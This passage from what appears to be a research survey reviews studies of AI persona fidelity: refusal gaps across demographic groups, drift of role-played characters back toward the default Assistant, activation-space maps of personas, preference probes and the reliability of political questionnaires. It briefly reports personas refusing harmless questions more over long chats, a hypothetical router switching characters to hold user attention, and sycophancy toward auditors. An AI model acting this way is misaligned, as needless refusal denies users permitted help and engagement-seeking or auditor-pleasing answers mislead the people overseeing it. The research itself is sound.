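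Dropping these refusals removed the disparity from the analysis, and scoring them as ordinary answers didn't restore it, because a polite refusal contains few biased words. By one word-based measure, answers to the questions about feelings showed 2.16 times as much bias toward North Koreans as toward Americans when refusals were excluded, but only 1.95 times as much when they were included. Including them therefore made the group that Llama refused more often look less badly treated. The first search for refusals also missed 20 that used a curly apostrophe in "can't", which lowered the measured refusal ratio on the questions about action from 1.76 to 1.15.

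Those prompts were about a group and did not ask the model to speak as a member of it. But *Behavioral Coherence* (Sharma, Mampally and colleagues, 2025) had the same Llama model complete a questionnaire about abortion stigma as different personas, and there too the model refused more often for some demographic groups than for others.

Researchers sometimes drop whole questions for the same reason. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) excluded questions from its main analysis if at least one model refused to answer them at all. These included questions about the respondent's position on the left-right scale and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. Contested questions like these are among the most useful for studying default values, so excluding them could make models look more neutral than they are.

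Leaving out missing answers can be harmless when they are spread evenly. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), human non-response rates differed little between groups, and adding the non-responses back into the data barely changed which groups and questions a model reproduced well (a rank correlation of 0.90). Llama's refusal rates were far less even, at 72% for North Koreans and 33% for Americans. Researchers can detect such a difference only if they record refusals by group before removing them.

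## Return to the default during long conversations and debates

Drift during a conversation is stronger evidence about a model's default values than one poor imitation, as long as the later answers move toward the model's default response and not merely away from the character. A model that imitates a character badly in a single answer may be unable to play the part. But ignorance of the character is a poor explanation when the model plays the part well at first and badly fifty exchanges later.

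### Fictional characters over a hundred rounds

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vain hunter Gaston, the office manager Michael Scott and the murderous computer HAL 9000. The models ranged from small versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each conversation lasted 102 rounds, and the persona prompt stayed at the top throughout. In some conversations, the user interviewed the character about subjects such as childhood and work, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a four-day plan for Lyon.

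To measure drift, the researchers cut each conversation at ten points, from the beginning to the last round, and added the same test questions after each cut, so the later questions were no harder than the earlier ones. One test was an interview about the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and another model scored it.

As conversations grew longer, a model's personality scores moved away from the character's profile and toward its scores with no persona. They came closer to the no-persona scores in task conversations than in interviews. Ratings of the character's knowledge, style and consistency fell significantly from round 7 onward in task conversations, but only in the final rounds of interviews.

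The wording of the answers also moved toward the default. The researchers searched for word patterns that distinguished answers in character from answers with no persona, such as "Magnificent" for Gaston and "As an AI" for the default. They found 41.27% fewer distinguishing patterns after the full conversation than at the start (95% confidence interval 36.50% to 45.73%). By then, the answers used the characters' patterns less often and the default's patterns more often.

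Larger models drifted less, but even the largest drifted. Across three size classes, each step up reduced the growth in personality error by 4.61 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 8.56). Every conversation fit within its model's context window, so the persona prompt was always available to the model.

A long conversation can apparently make a persona more cautious than the model's default instead of returning it to that default. At the start, the personas already refused harmless questions more often than the models did with no persona, and in interviews they refused even more as the conversation went on. For example, Gemma 3 27B, playing the scheming witch Mary Sibley, at first answered a question about staging a massacre for a television show but refused it after 102 rounds.

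### Partisans in debate

*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* describes an earlier, more political test. The researchers had a model write life stories for 40 Republican and 40 Democratic agents. The debates also included a third agent whose only instruction was "You are an American", which is still a persona, though a minimal one.

The agents debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Before the debate and after each round of replies, they rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. No agent saw another's score or its own earlier ones. The researchers ran each debate 40 times with different life stories and averaged the scores.

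In the main experiment, which used GPT-3.5, the default agent barely moved and the partisans moved toward it. On three of the topics, the default agent leaned toward the Democrat, and the Republican changed most. On illegal immigration, it favoured neither side, and both partisans moved toward the middle. Most of the change happened in the first round. In Mistral 7B, only the partisan further from the default agent moved.

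The default agent might have persuaded the others, so the researchers removed it. The partisans still moved in the same direction. Pairs of Republicans also became more moderate when they debated each other, as did pairs of Democrats. Agreeing with the other speaker does not explain this well, because the two held similar views to begin with. Real people can become more polarised instead, as like-minded Labour or Conservative supporters did after discussions in an experiment by Sara Hobolt and colleagues that the study cites.

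In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) ran similar debates with newer models, including Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o-mini. A separate model scored the agents' statements, so the results did not depend on self-ratings. Republican agents again shifted toward the neutral agent, while Democratic and neutral agents stayed roughly where they started. But on some topics, like-minded agents hardened their views, which a constant pull toward the default would not produce.

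The debate format may have caused some of the Republican shift. The partisans were instructed to win over the neutral agent, and speakers can soften their arguments to persuade someone without changing their own views. On most topics, Republicans also moved toward the Democrats when they knew they were giving a closing statement, but not when the debate ended without one. Closing statements are often conciliatory, whatever the speaker believes.

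### Changing the model's leaning

If agents drift toward the model's default, changing the default should change their final positions. The researchers who ran the earlier debates tested this by fine-tuning Mistral 7B (training it further on a small set of examples). They had a Republican agent answer 100 political questions 20 times each, trained the model on the 2,000 answers, and repeated the debates with the original persona prompts.

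Before training on Republican answers, the default agent ended the racism debate with a score of 8.4. Afterwards it ended between 5.1 and 1.9, depending on how many parameters the training could adjust. An additional stage of preference training lowered the score to 0.4. The partisan agents' scores also shifted in the Republican direction. Training on Democratic answers had the opposite effect or left scores almost unchanged.

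The researchers concluded that agents align with the model's bias, even after training has changed that bias. However, the same weights produce every agent's answers, so the training may have shifted the Democrat directly, before the debate began. The published graphs are consistent with this. After Republican training, every agent rated climate change as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious. The experiment shows that the same training can move both the default and the personas, but it does not by itself show that personas drift toward the default as they talk.

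To tell whether training has shifted every answer or only the position toward which agents drift, researchers need to compare the changes within each debate, allowing for where each agent started. Suppose the default agent is at 8, and a Democrat starts at 10 and moves halfway toward it, ending at 9. Training then lowers the default agent to 4. If training lowers every answer by four points, the Democrat will start at 6 and end at 5, a fall of one point as before. If it changes only the position toward which agents drift, the Democrat will start at 10 and end at 7, a fall of three points.

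### Agreement between speakers

*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) analysed changes of this kind in discussions between two copies of the same model. They discussed 12 statements on subjects ranging from vaccination to whether pizza is better than sushi. Each copy started with an assigned opinion from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The researchers asked for its opinion again after each of five rounds, without leaving the question in the conversation.

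They modelled each change of opinion as the sum of several influences. Leaving out the way these weaken over time, the formula is

change = a(p − x) + b(t − x) + c(2 − x) + k(f − x)

Here x is the agent's current opinion, p is its partner's, and t is a point of attraction for the topic, estimated from the discussions. The third term represents a tendency to agree with any statement, since 2 means strong agreement. The last term applies only to the second speaker and represents attachment to f, the first speaker's opening opinion. a, b, c and k are the strengths of these influences.

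Negated statements help distinguish a view about the topic from a general tendency to agree. An agent that thinks vaccinations are necessary should reject the statement that they are not, while an agent that tends to agree with whatever it reads may accept both statements.

In all six models, attraction to a topic position explained more of the changes in opinion than any other single influence. The partner's influence came second in most models. The partner's estimated effect tended to be larger than the topic's in GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the two most capable models, but their opinions also moved least. The tendency to agree was nearly as strong as the topic's attraction in Llama 3.1 8B, close to zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok, and reversed in Qwen 2.5 7B. It is therefore a serious alternative explanation for drift in some models, but not in general.

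The topic position t was often close to the opinion the model gave when it had no assigned view. This is better evidence of attraction to the default than attraction to t alone, because the formula allows t to be any position on the scale. One exception was DolphinMixtral, a model whose developers had tried to remove its alignment training. It ended discussions about music with much more agreement than in its default opinion.

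Brockers and colleagues also fine-tuned five versions of Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, one for each opinion level, and assigned each version the opinion it had learned. The position agents drifted toward rose with the trained opinion. It was negative for agents that strongly denied the importance of climate change, which did not happen in the other models. Because the formula describes changes between rounds, this is better evidence than the Mistral experiment that training can change where agents drift. However, the trained and assigned opinions always matched, so the training may only have helped agents stay where they started. Training a model toward one opinion and assigning it another would distinguish these possibilities.

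### Movement toward the middle

As in single answers, movement toward the midpoint can look like a pull toward the default. If a Republican agent's rating of climate change rises from 2 to 4, it moves closer to both the midpoint of 5 and a default of 9. The two explanations predict different results only when the rating starts between the midpoint and the default or passes the midpoint.

*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) had seven models talk as people with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, or with no persona. They talked with another model that listened and asked simple questions. Three models then rated the visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 36. Between turns 6 and 18, the ratings fell by 3.50 points for the high-symptom persona and 2.40 for the moderate one. They rose by less than half a point for the low-symptom persona and for models with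 no persona.

In a separate experiment with single answers, the moderate persona scored 15.6, below the midpoint of 18, and models with no persona scored 2.2. In conversation, the moderate persona's score fell further below the midpoint, whereas a pull toward the middle would have raised it. The discussions that Brockers and colleagues analysed are also evidence against a universal pull toward the middle. Opinions moved toward a strong version of the consensus view on questions with a scientific consensus, although they settled closer to neutral on matters of taste.

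The ADHD ratings have a different weakness. A model scores near zero by default, but so would any speaker discussing something that reveals no symptoms. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, tested the effect of topic by replacing open conversation with fixed questions about lectures, group work and homework. This removed up to 97% of the drift. The models could still play the role late in a conversation when the questions gave them a reason to. Some of the original decline may have been realistic, since a student with ADHD might also show fewer symptoms once the conversation moved to another topic.

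### Fading instructions

A persona prompt may also lose influence as more text follows it. Language models use a mechanism called attention to weight earlier words when they produce the next one. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tracked how much of this weight LLaMA 2 7B gave to its opening instructions. The share stayed almost constant within a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. In separate tests, the larger LLaMA 2 Chat 70B followed its instructions less reliably over eight rounds. Li and colleagues point out that the two effects occurred together, which doesn't prove that one caused the other.

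Many of the instructions tested had nothing to do with values, such as one telling the model always to reply in French. A model could lapse into English after several rounds because the instruction's effect had weakened, even if it had no preference for English.

A persona prompt that loses all its influence should leave something close to the default response. Fading can therefore explain why drift ends there, even if the model has no preference for its default. If fading is the cause, a hundred rounds of conversation would reveal little that a researcher couldn't learn by leaving out the persona.

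A model can also drift toward its conversation partner's persona instead of its own default. In tests by Li and colleagues, agents gradually lost their own instructions and adopted their partner's. A model speaking to a cheerful partner might therefore become more cheerful than either its persona or its default. Long conversations can even weaken the Assistant persona, as *ContextEcho* (2026) found in coding sessions.

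If fading alone explained the drift, repeating the persona prompt should largely stop it. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tried this in 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6. The models again played students with high or moderate ADHD symptoms. With no intervention, their average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 out of 54 over 28 turns, so drift still occurs in recent models.

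Repeating the whole persona slowed the later decline by 35% to 38%, and a short reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. The software removed each repetition after one reply, but the judges scored two replies together, so the method probably understates the effect of a permanent reminder. But in additional runs, repeating the persona five times instead of three hardly helped, reducing the average fall between checkpoints from 2.19 points to 2.12. The persona's fading influence seems to explain part of the drift, and the rest could come from the subject of the conversation, the model's own earlier replies or a pull toward the default.

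A more specific instruction reduced the decline by 87%. To write it, another model compared the agent's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start, then told it which symptoms to show more or less. The agents were evidently still able to play the role. However, the instructions drew on scores for the same 18 items that the judges used, so the agents were told roughly what they would be scored on. The 87% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well they would have kept up the rest of the persona.

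### Remembering a persona and enacting it

A model can retain information about a persona without acting on it. In *Stable Personas*, the agents also completed a questionnaire about their own symptoms at each checkpoint. The high-symptom persona's answers changed by only 0.20 points while its visible symptoms fell by 3.50. Researchers who checked only the questionnaire would have concluded that the persona was stable.

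*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes a more dramatic case involving Paul, a personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. After receiving a series of automatic check-in messages between conversations with its user, the agent referred to Paul as someone else and denied that it could contact the user on Discord, the chat service they were using at the time.

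A software fault caused the failure. The software supplied the persona prompt when a session began but left it out when the session resumed, while the conversation history, with all its information about Paul, remained. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repetitive messages displaced the persona, but the failure never occurred in 46 tests with the persona prompt present on every turn, including a replay of the original conversation.

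This fault allowed separate tests of the prompt and the history. None of 20 sessions failed when the prompt was present on every turn, but 37 of 40 failed when it was missing from resumed turns. Increasing the number of automatic messages from 1 to 15 did not make failure more likely. Restoring the prompt prevented the failure in all ten sessions tested. However, removing it did not always end the role. None of 20 agents treated Paul as someone else after a conversation with a human that included many details about him.

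Some agents appeared to recover when the user corrected them, but most of these had not returned to the persona. When Fraile Navarro asked them who was speaking, only 1 of 18 answered as Paul. The others identified themselves as Claude, and some described "Paul" as the name of the bot. In contrast, all 17 agents whose persona prompt had remained answered as Paul. Fraile Navarro revised the categories used for these counts after the coders disagreed, but the original categories gave a similar result (0 of 18 against 15 of 17).

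The experiment shows that a model can recall a persona without staying in the role, and that it can fall back on its familiar role instead. It is less informative about gradual drift, because the persona prompt disappeared abruptly. In the conversations Luz de Araujo and colleagues studied, the personas weakened even though the prompt remained.

Fraile Navarro tested one model in one software setup. The agents that reverted still had a long system prompt from that software, which may have encouraged them to identify as Claude. The test also concerned identity rather than values, so an agent could call itself Claude and keep the opinions it had expressed as Paul. To find out whether its values had reverted too, a researcher would need to give Paul opinions that differ from Claude's defaults, then ask about them before and after removing the persona prompt.

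## The default persona inside the network

When a model slips out of a persona, its answers alone often can't show whether it is drawn to its default or the persona prompt has lost influence. Some researchers have therefore examined the network's internal activity to see where the Assistant persona sits among the characters a model can play, and whether those characters share one set of preferences.

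### Activations, directions and probes

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every word or word fragment as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers treat each list as a point in space. If each list had only two numbers, a model's average activations might be (5, 2) when it answers by default and (1, 4) when it plays a pirate. Subtracting the pirate's numbers from the default's gives (4, −2), the direction from the pirate to the default. The point (3, 3) is halfway between them.

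A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to predict something such as how strongly a model favours a task. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the relevant information, but the model may barely use it, as in Robbani's study of Mistral-7B. To test whether a direction in the activations affects the model's output, researchers can steer the model, which means adding the direction to its activations as it runs.

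### Mapping 275 roles

Lu and colleagues mapped the characters available to three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

1. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, including editor, lawyer, ghost and hive, and wrote five prompts for each.
2. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. One question asked how the character viewed people who take credit for others' work.
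3. Another model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all. An answer that adopted some of the role but still identified its speaker as an AI counted as partial.
4. The researchers averaged the activations from full and partial performances separately, which gave 377 to 463 "role vectors" per model.
5. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on.

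Between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation. The first component was nearly the same in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants toward one end and bards, ghosts and sea monsters toward the other.

Lu and colleagues then located the default persona by averaging activations from answers given with no system prompt or with an instruction such as "Respond as yourself". On a scale where the most extreme roles sit at 0 and 1, the default was 0.03 from the nearest end of the first component and 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearest end of each of the next nine.

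On the first component, a pull toward the default differs in direction from a general shrinking toward the middle, because a character that becomes more like the default moves away from the average role. On the other components, the default is closer to the middle, so the two effects would be harder to tell apart.

The Assistant Axis is the default's average activation minus the average of the fully played roles. It closely matched the first component. However, it measures how much a character resembles the Assistant, not what the character values. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but a model that had just played the demon gave harmful answers more often.

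### Moving a model along the axis

To test whether the axis affects role-play, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. Without steering, the models usually took on the job but still identified themselves as AI. Asked where it came from while playing an economist, Qwen named the Alibaba laboratory that developed it. After the researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it claimed to come from São Paulo.

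All three models took on new identities more often when steered this way. Llama adopted human and nonhuman identities about equally, while Gemma's were mostly nonhuman. With stronger steering, both produced mystical, theatrical prose that the prompts didn't call for. Steering a model away from the Assistant can therefore make it more likely to take on a role, but doesn't by itself lead to the right character. The test questions were about identity ("Who are you?"), so the results don't show that the economist's opinions became more accurate.

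Some of the axis exists before post-training. Lu and colleagues took the axis from post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the corresponding base models as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". When steered toward the Assistant, the models described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The researchers concluded that the Assistant draws mainly on helpful human characters in the training text and later acquires other associations, such as being an AI. If persona answers drift toward the voice of a helpful professional, the developers' post-training choices may be only part of the cause.

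Researchers can also use the axis to track a model's persona during a conversation. In simulated chats of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the Assistant when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in the emotional or self-reflective conversations mentioned earlier. The content of the latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous answer.

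A model's position therefore seems to depend more on the user's latest request than on a pull that builds up over time. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a broker of illegal insider information and moved back toward the Assistant as the user asked for ordinary explanations. When the user then asked about obtaining a fake passport, it refused in half of the reruns. Lu and colleagues describe this return toward the Assistant as an "Assistant attractor". The return also fits the finding that fictional characters came closer to the default in task conversations than in interviews.

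### A probe for preferences

Gilg and colleagues tested whether different characters represent their preferences in the same way, which the Assistant Axis can't show. They repeatedly gave Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B pairs of tasks and had them choose one from each pair to complete. The 6,000 tasks included mathematics problems, stories, everyday requests and requests for help with crimes.

From these choices, they estimated a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more the model favours it. The estimates assume that choices are noisy and that a larger gap between two utilities makes the choice more consistent. The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the activations at the end of each task's text:

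predicted utility = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The x values are activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The probe's training data came from 4,000 tasks with no persona prompt, so it included only the Assistant's choices. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen. A probe that used another model's representation of the task text did worse, so the content of the tasks doesn't fully explain these results.

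Next, the researchers gave Gemma six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and Damien Kross, an evil character who enjoys other people's suffering. They measured each persona's utilities separately. Kross's utilities correlated at −0.146 with the Assistant's, so the predictions of a probe that had learned only the Assistant's preferences should have correlated with Kross's utilities at about −0.146. Instead, when the researchers applied their probe to activations recorded under the Kross prompt, the correlation was +0.243.

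The probe seems to have found a scale that Gemma uses for whichever character it is playing, although the same task can score differently for different characters. When Gemma's response carried out a task, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below benign ones for the Assistant, but 1.15 points above them for Kross. In Qwen, the gap shrank without reversing.

A correlation of 0.243 is weak, since it accounts for only about 6% of the variation in Kross's utilities. The results across all seven characters are more convincing. The researchers trained a probe on each character, including the Assistant, and tested it on the other six. In all 42 cases, the probe did better than the similarity between the two characters' preferences would predict, and the average correlation was about 0.44.

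The direction also affects choices. When the researchers steered with it, adding it to one task's activations and subtracting it from the other's, they could move the chance that a persona chose a given task from about 5% to about 95%. Steering could even make Kross choose a benign task over a harmful one, against his instructions. This is evidence against the direction representing obedience to the persona prompt rather than preference, because greater obedience should have made him choose the harmful task whichever one they steered.

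### Shared machinery without shared preferences

Gilg and colleagues found evidence against the idea that every character is a mask over the Assistant. They trained probes on one non-Assistant persona and applied them to another. If both personas were masks, the probes' mistakes should resemble the Assistant's preferences. After the researchers statistically removed the second persona's actual preferences, the predictions correlated at 0.672 with the training persona's preferences and at 0.293 with the Assistant's.

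When the researchers also removed the training persona's preferences, the remainder resembled several characters. It most resembled the mathematician, followed by the Assistant, which was about level with two others. The researchers concluded that the Assistant was not a special attractor.

In Gemma, then, prompted personas seem to share the machinery for preferring things but not the preferences. This weakens the argument that persona errors reveal one hidden set of values. If those values persisted under every character and used this machinery, the probe should still have scored cruelty low when Gemma played Kross.

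The result doesn't fully rule out hidden values. Gilg and colleagues studied choices between tasks rather than political or moral opinions, and they did not measure persona errors because they had no real people to compare the personas with. A leaning shared across personas could also affect answers through a different direction, since the probe's direction isn't the only one that tracks preferences.

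The sharing may not extend to characters created by fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, the Assistant's probe scored −0.10 on predicting the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe scored +0.05 on predicting the Assistant's. Yet in Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on the ordinary model did better than the baseline for all 11 fine-tuned characters. Gilg and colleagues suggest that smaller models may be more likely to use the same representation for different characters' preferences.

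### The case for something beneath the personas

Marks and colleagues place a "router" view between the shoggoth and operating-system views. In this view, post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing which character speaks. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might switch characters until one holds the user's attention, even if no character has that goal. A router could also cause persona errors. If training taught the network to substitute a mild character for a requested villain, the errors would all be in the same direction, although the mild character might be playing its own part faithfully.

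Their most suggestive evidence for something beneath the personas is a coin-flip experiment. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide Claude's task. Heads meant calculating a dice probability, and tails meant writing code to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, which varied the tasks and swapped the sides of the coin, Claude consistently favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task. Its base model typically gave each side about a 50% chance.

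The Assistant wasn't speaking in these messages, so its preferences affected text outside its own lines. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired preferences that match the Assistant's. It may instead have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text. Marks and colleagues don't claim to know which explanation is right. They also note that post-trained models usually continue text much as base models do outside a chat format, which is evidence against a strong shoggoth view. In any case, the preferences in the coin test were the Assistant's, so the test does not reveal a separate set of values.

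In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence that the Assistant persists inside prompted personas. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They compared Gemma 3 4B's default persona with four roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories the model wrote.

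Danilov and colleagues concluded that a role-play persona keeps a core of the Assistant and adds to it. One feature that makes the model validate a user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the default persona and for every role. On average, features linked to the Assistant's typical behaviour were active in 81.8% of default samples and 56.6% of role-play samples, but in no more than 2.2% of stories. The main findings also held in Llama 3.1 8B.

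This is compatible with the results from Gilg and colleagues, because a character can keep the Assistant's habit of reassuring people while ranking tasks differently. But the comparison with stories has a weakness. In the default and role-play samples, a user expressed an emotion to the model, whereas in the story samples the user only asked for a story. The features may therefore respond to being in a conversation rather than to the Assistant's presence in a role. A researcher could test whether these features matter for fidelity by comparing the survey answers a model gives when told to be a soldier with those it writes for a soldier in a story. If the Assistant's traits distort the role, the answers in the story should be more accurate.

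The Assistant persona also has a special role when models judge whether they wrote a text. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), Llama 3.1 70B summarised news articles as 22 different characters. It then judged, as each character or as the Assistant, whether it had written each summary. The further a character's activations were from the Assistant's, the less often the model, answering as the Assistant, claimed that character's summaries as its own (r = −0.88).

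For distinctive characters such as a pirate or Shakespeare, the best guide to whether they would claim a text as their own was how much more predictable it was to them than to the Assistant. G. tried 22 other characters in the Assistant's place, but the Assistant was still among the three best reference points for seven of the eight most distinctive characters. This makes the Assistant unusual as a standard for recognising style, not as a source of values.

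Other evidence suggests that what a model absorbs in training depends on the character it is playing. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on stories in which different types of character, such as helpful and dismissive ones, each reacted to the same trigger in their own way. The Assistant mostly picked up the behaviour of characters that resembled it. When a system prompt made it sarcastic, sarcastic characters had more influence. If a fixed Assistant lay beneath every role, it should have continued to learn mainly from helpful characters.

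### Distance from the Assistant and fidelity

If the Assistant distorts other roles, a model should imitate people better when its activations are less like the Assistant's. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) came close to testing this, although it studied chatbot users rather than social groups. Jeong, Lee and colleagues had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on the same dialogues from the user's and the assistant's points of view, then subtracted the average assistant activations from the average user activations to get a "user" direction. This direction pointed modestly away from most of the Assistant-like traits they tested.

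The model then played a confused student in mathematics tutoring sessions, and another model rated how closely it resembled real students. Across 3,150 conversations, ratings tended to be higher when the model's activations were more user-like (r = 0.426, or 0.314 after controlling for reply length). The correlation was much stronger for writing style (0.518) than for behavior (0.195). The conversations came from seven kinds of prompt, so a better prompt could have both made the activations more user-like and raised the ratings.

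To test the causal link, the model was steered toward the user direction. This raised overall similarity only from 2.61 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and the whole increase came from writing style. The table shows how often messages contained four kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Real students | Model without steering | Model with strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
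| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Making a mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| Asking for clarification | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

Steering made misunderstandings more realistic, but it exaggerated doubt and mistakes and blurred the differences between students. When the prompt described a particular student's writing style, strong steering lowered the similarity score from 3.49 to 3.20. Moving a model away from the Assistant therefore does not necessarily bring it closer to the person it is meant to imitate.

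A similar test for social groups would need to keep the group constant, because groups further from the default would show larger errors even if the pull toward it were equal for all of them. Researchers could have the model play one persona, such as a rural churchgoer, and steer it slightly toward and away from the Assistant. If the Assistant causes the persona's errors, steering toward it should move the persona's survey answers closer to the default response, and steering away should move them closer to the answers of real rural churchgoers.

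## What questionnaires measure when a model answers them

To study a model's default values without personas, a researcher can give the model a self-report questionnaire. Software sends the model one statement at a time, such as "The rich are too highly taxed", with a list of permitted answers and an instruction to pick one. The software then scores the answers as it would a person's.

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, show that this method gives consistent results. They gave 26 models three political questionnaires ten times each: the Political Compass, SapplyValues (46 statements) and 8Values (70 statements). On the Political Compass, 25 of the 26 models landed in the libertarian-left quadrant. Differences between models accounted for 88% to 96% of the variation in scores, so a model's position changed little from one run to the next.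 The economic scales of the three questionnaires also ranked the models in nearly the same order (correlations of 0.91 to 0.92). A complete run takes 178 short answers per model and no human respondents, so it is easy to repeat when a new model comes out. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, had already found that 24 earlier models leaned left on several tests.

The questionnaires agree less about authority. SapplyValues and 8Values each have a scale for it, but the models' scores on the two correlated at −0.19, even with the scales' directions aligned. The Political Compass's social scale correlated at 0.74 with the 8Values scale but at 0.03 with the SapplyValues scale. Whether a model counts as libertarian can therefore depend on which questionnaire it answers.

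### Forced answers and rephrased questions

Much of the doubt about this method dates from early 2024, when *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies that had given the Political Compass to language models. Ten used prompts that forced the model to choose an option. When Röttger and colleagues removed that instruction and tested ten models of the time, even the model that chose most often picked a single option for only about three quarters of the statements, and three of the four GPT versions never picked one.

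In 95 of 100 of these unusable answers, the model emphasised that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it argued for both sides. Only six were refusals. A forced choice may still reveal a weak leaning, but it is scored the same way as a position the model takes without being pushed.

Small changes in the prompt's wording also changed the scores. Mistral 7B's economic score was −3.6 when the prompt asked for its "perspective" on each statement and −6.0 when the prompt asked how it "perceived" the statement. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 when asked how it "perceived" the statements and −3.2 when told to "state" its opinion. Both differences were larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Political Compass website in 2020. However, both models stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant under all ten phrasings, so the direction of the result was much more reliable than its size.

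In a final experiment, the models wrote free text, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance on each statement. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in multiple-choice form but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral did the same for 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement.

Röttger and colleagues describe this as a shift toward right-leaning and libertarian answers, but a general drop in agreement could explain much of it. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* classifies agreement as the authoritarian answer to 25 statements on the social scale and the libertarian answer to 10. If a model switched from agreeing to disagreeing on a random selection of these, 71% of the changes would be toward the libertarian answer. The actual figures were 69% for Mistral and 85% for GPT-3.5.

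### The order of the options

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found a more basic problem. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau uses to collect facts such as people's sex, income and health insurance. Every model favoured whichever answer was labelled "A", and small models did so most strongly.

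To remove this bias, the researchers averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options. The base models then gave almost every option the same probability, whatever the question. For example, they split about evenly on whether they had given birth in the past year, although most real respondents answer no. Post-trained models' answers varied more between questions. But even GPT-4, whose answers were closest to the census, was nearer to the real answers than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

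A model has no sex or income, so an even split may be a reasonable response to some of these questions. But the pattern also appeared on opinion polls, where it affects which groups a model seems to represent. If a model splits 50/50 on a policy while one group splits 55/45 and another splits 90/10, the model will match the first group more closely, even if it has learned nothing from either.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use this to reinterpret the results of Santurkar and colleagues. In those polls, the groups that base models matched best (moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people on lower incomes) had the most evenly spread answers in their demographic categories, while widowed people and people over 65, whom the models matched badly, had the least evenly spread. The poor match with older people may therefore reflect how much they agree with one another rather than what they believe.

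Option order still matters in newer models. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, option order, language and the phrasing of the instructions each significantly affected both Political Compass scores in tests on all seven models with more than a billion parameters.

### What a share of variance describes

Sakhawat and colleagues also repeated the rephrasing test, and their results seem to contradict the earlier ones. They gave seven newer models the same kind of opening questions ("What is your view on...", "How do you perceive..."). Differences between models explained more than 90% of the variation on eight of the nine scales and 73% on the SapplyValues authority scale, while phrasing explained at most 2%.

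Part of the improvement is real. Each model's economic score had a standard deviation of between 0.12 and 0.40 across the ten phrasings, which typically means a gap of about 0.4 to 1.2 points between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring phrasings. In 2024, the gap was 1.7 points for GPT-3.5 and 2.4 for Mistral.

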